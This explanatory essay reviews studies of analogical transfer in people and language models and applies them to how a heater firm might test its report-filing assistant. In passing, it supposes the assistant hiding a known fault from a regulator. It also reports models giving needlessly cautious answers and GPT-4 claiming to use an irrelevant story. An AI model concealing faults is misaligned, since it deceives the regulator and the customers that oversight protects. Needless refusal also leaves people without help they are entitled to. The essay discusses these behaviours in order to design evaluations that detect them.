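Gick and Holyoak needed different students to compare having a hint from the start with having none, because attempting a puzzle changes a person. The heater firm can give the same assistant the same job a thousand times, with and without a reminder, starting from an identical state each time. This makes hint experiments much more precise for models. However, a thousand runs of one model are more like a thousand attempts by one person than a sample of a thousand people. To learn whether a training method works in general, researchers have to train several models with it.

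People also choose what to attend to. Most research on human transfer uses school pupils, university students and military trainees, and *Transfer Learning in Humans* points out that they may have little interest in the material. A poor result could mean they paid little attention. Training updates a model on every example, so their weak results may underestimate what the same lessons could teach a model.

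Deployed models do not forget their training as people do, but they lose whatever was only in the prompt. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) reports that GPT-3 could use the fortress story to solve the radiation problem, but returned to its earlier, wrong solution once the story was no longer in the prompt. Most experiments on analogy in language models put the old case in the prompt, whereas the firm's chats would have changed the assistant's parameters. A model that readily uses a story in its prompt might still fail to draw on a similar case from fine-tuning.

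### Noticing, applying and choosing an analogy

Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 several kinds of analogy problem. In one, the letters "a b c d" change to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, giving "i j k m". GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most of the tests, though the students were better at recognising stories with the same causal structure.

Like people, GPT-3 seemed to have trouble noticing that an earlier story was relevant. It solved the radiation problem after reading the fortress story alone, failed when two irrelevant stories were added, and succeeded again when told to consider the earlier stories. This was an informal test of one old model. The radiation problem is famous and had probably appeared in its training data, but GPT-3 did not find the standard solution without help, so memory alone cannot explain its success.

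Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such results depended on familiar material. They changed the order of the alphabet or replaced its letters with symbols. On average across all the alphabets, people solved 75 per cent of the simplest letter problems and GPT-4 solved 45 per cent. They also altered number puzzles that involve filling a blank in a three-by-three grid.

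| Solver | Original grid | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

Moving the blank in a puzzle hurt GPT-4's performance, but replacing every digit did not, even though replacing the digits changes the puzzle's appearance far more. The blank always came last in the original puzzles, which suits a model trained to continue text, and this may be why moving it mattered. A person judging surface distance would probably have ranked replacing the digits as the larger change.

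Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that models can also generalise to altered alphabets. They argued that these problems also require counting through an unfamiliar sequence, which the models did badly. If so, a model may fail an altered task because it is weak at some other skill the task needs. The dispute concerned old models with simple prompts, so it provides little evidence about what current systems can do.

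A model can also draw too many analogies. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) gave business students and GPT-4 two stories, followed by one of two problems. One story, the radiation story, could help with the problem of supplying a factory without overloading any one route. The other was about shipwrecked sailors who believed dolphins pushed people to safety, because those pushed out to sea never returned to say otherwise. It could help explain why a training course that impressed the volunteers who finished it failed across the whole company.

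| Problem | Students, no hint | Students, hint | GPT-4, no hint | GPT-4, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 6% | 9% | 7% | 100% |
| Training course | 20% | 37% | 93% | 100% |

On the factory problem, GPT-4 fits the pattern of failing to notice a useful idea but applying it easily after a hint. However, the hint, which said that one of the stories could help, also made GPT-4 less selective. It claimed to have used the irrelevant story in 29 of 30 runs, whereas students did so in 12 of 92 cases.

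The training-course result shows how pre-training complicates such tests. Without a hint, GPT-4 gave the right explanation in 14 of 15 runs but never reported using the dolphin story. It may have learned about this error, survivorship bias, in pre-training. To find out whether the story helped, researchers would have to give the model the problem without the story.

Some models also have trouble applying a relation they have identified, a step people usually find easier than identifying it. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested small open models on items such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to". They first checked that a model knew both authors. When it still failed, they replaced the first pair with one that had worked in another item, which corrected up to 38 per cent of the errors. For the remaining errors, they copied internal activity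 from the first pair's second name to the word "as". This corrected up to another 38 per cent, which suggests that the model had often identified the relation but not carried it over to the second pair. They chose the layers that gave the largest improvement, so the second figure is probably too high.

Larger models compare stories much better than small ones. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank stories by how closely they paralleled another story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while small Llama models scored about 0.35. In a separate test on parallel phrases in sermons, the small models' internal activity was a far better guide to the right phrases than their answers were. But choosing phrases that were close together in the text worked even better, so the internal activity is weak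 evidence that the models had understood the parallels.

Newer models can still miss an unstated condition. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tested 14 models on 100 situations like this. In other versions, they stated the condition outright, added an irrelevant sentence, or changed the situation so that the condition no longer applied.

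| Model | Unstated condition | Irrelevant sentence added | Stated condition | Condition no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 72% | 94% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 83% | 92% | 60% |

Opus 4.6 seems better than GPT-5.4 at noticing the unstated condition, but it often gave the same cautious answer when there was no reason to. Asking models to list preconditions before answering raised their accuracy by only 4 points on average when a condition applied, and lowered it by about 38 points when none did. If the heater firm tested a reminder only on dangerous faults, it could miss the same problem. It would also need to test jobs with trivial complaints, to check that the assistant doesn't report everything as a danger.

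Li and colleagues argue that models represent the condition internally but do not use it. In two open models, a simple classifier could identify from internal activity whether the condition applied, with 88 and 94.5 per cent accuracy. However, the versions of each situation were worded differently, so the classifier may have partly detected the wording. Copying in activity from a prompt that stated the condition moved one model strongly towards the right answer but had no effect on the other. Models that fail in similar ways may therefore need different fixes.

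*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of far analogy. Its 200 puzzles show coloured grids that change the way something familiar does, such as ice melting in hot water or candles burning down on a cake. The solver has to work out the change from a few examples. People got 58 per cent of answers exactly right on one attempt, while GPT-5.2 solved 48 per cent of the puzzles in at least one of 12 attempts. On puzzles about pulleys, Gemini 3 Pro always identified a suitable analogy and solved 67 per cent, while GPT-5.2 never identified one and solved none. This suggests that the obstacle is noticing the analogy, at least for pulleys, though a model that understands the grid better may also find it easier to name the analogy.

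These results reflect different failures. GPT-3 and GPT-4 sometimes needed a hint, small open models also struggled to apply relations, and newer models often recall ideas unprompted and apply their relations, but use them where they don't belong. The models in *ARCANA* were already behind the leading systems when it appeared. People also do poorly on the radiation problem without a hint, and *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) cites this to argue that requiring spontaneous analogy from AI is too strict a standard.

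### ARC-AGI-3 and skill in unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns games it has not seen before. The system gets no instructions, so it has to explore to work out how the game responds and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported in March that people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The model scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

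This rise in eight months is strong evidence against any fixed limit on models' ability to handle unfamiliar tasks. It also shows how quickly findings about models can go out of date, while Gick and Holyoak's 1980 results still describe people fairly well. Scores in the two setups differed by almost 30 points, so a low score may reflect the test conditions as well as the model's ability.

It is harder to say how far any model had to transfer its knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became vulnerable to overfitting as developers trained on similar material, and the same could happen to games. A system can also score highly without transfer. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, wrote a program that systematically explored each game without any training. It solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels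 in a preview version, more than the language-model agents of the time. The benchmark also measures how efficiently a system uses its moves, which should make blind searching less rewarding.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these benchmarks, reports that the tasks that are hard for people are not generally the ones that are hard for AI systems. If that holds for current models, human ratings of how novel a game feels will not reliably predict the models' scores.

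None of this tests intent in the sense that matters to the heater firm. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists "goal acquisition, and alignment" among the abilities the games require. A player has to discover the goal that the designers built into a game, but it then earns its score by pursuing that goal. The assistant, by contrast, may know exactly what the regulator wants and have a reason not to provide it.

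A modified game could test whether a player's success or its obedience declines without the other as games become less familiar. The designers could tell the player never to destroy blue objects, build levels where destroying one saves several moves, and score winning and obedience separately.

### Measuring distance from undisclosed data

Developers of leading models generally do not publish their pre-training data, so an outsider cannot look up how close a new task is to it. Thalmann and Schulz recommend testing an ability with unfamiliar tasks from several fields, to separate the ability from experience. But someone must still judge what is unfamiliar to a model that has learned from much of the web. The heater firm could combine several indirect measures of familiarity.

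| Measure | How the firm could use it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with public text | Search an open collection of web pages for documents like its reports | Private, licensed and AI-written training data, and likeness in method or purpose |
| The model's surprise | Calculate how predictable the model finds a report | Whether familiar words describe an unfamiliar decision |
| Altered tasks | Change the form's layout or invent a new regulator, then compare results | Whether the change also made the task harder |
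| Recent material | Use rules issued after the model's training ended | Likeness to older rules |
| Results before fine-tuning | Give the original model the job with a few sample reports | Whether success comes from memory or a general skill |
| An open stand-in | Repeat the test on a model with published training data | Differences between the two models and their data |

Surprise has the most precise definition. If a text has n tokens and the model gives token i the probability pᵢ after reading those before it, the average surprise is

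−(1/n) × (log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + … + log₂ pₙ).

If every token has a probability of 1/8, the result is 3 bits per token, and if each has a probability of 1/64, it is 6. The measure requires these probabilities, which some companies do not provide. Fine-tuning also changes them, so the result describes the finished model and not its pre-training data alone.

A model's accuracy can depend on how predictable the answer is, even when the method of solution stays the same. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It was right 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13 per cent when the answer was an unlikely one. A measure of transfer distance based only on the decoding rule would have put both tasks at the same distance.

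Scoring the whole text may be the wrong way to measure honesty, though, because a report that lists the thermostat fault and one that leaves it out could both score 3 bits per token. The firm could instead compare the probabilities of the two versions at the point where the fault should appear, using the same complaints each time. That would more directly measure the assistant's tendency to disclose faults, but it would no longer measure distance.

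Searching for similar documents can also make firms look more honest than they are. Firms that successfully hide a fault publish no recall notice, and documents about those that were caught may use the language of news reports or court judgments. If 900 of the 1,000 closest public documents were recall notices in which a firm admits a fault, the filing job would look familiar and the examples reassuringly honest, but the cases of concealment would be underrepresented. The search should therefore include news reports and court judgments, and someone should record what each firm did as well as how closely the wording matches.
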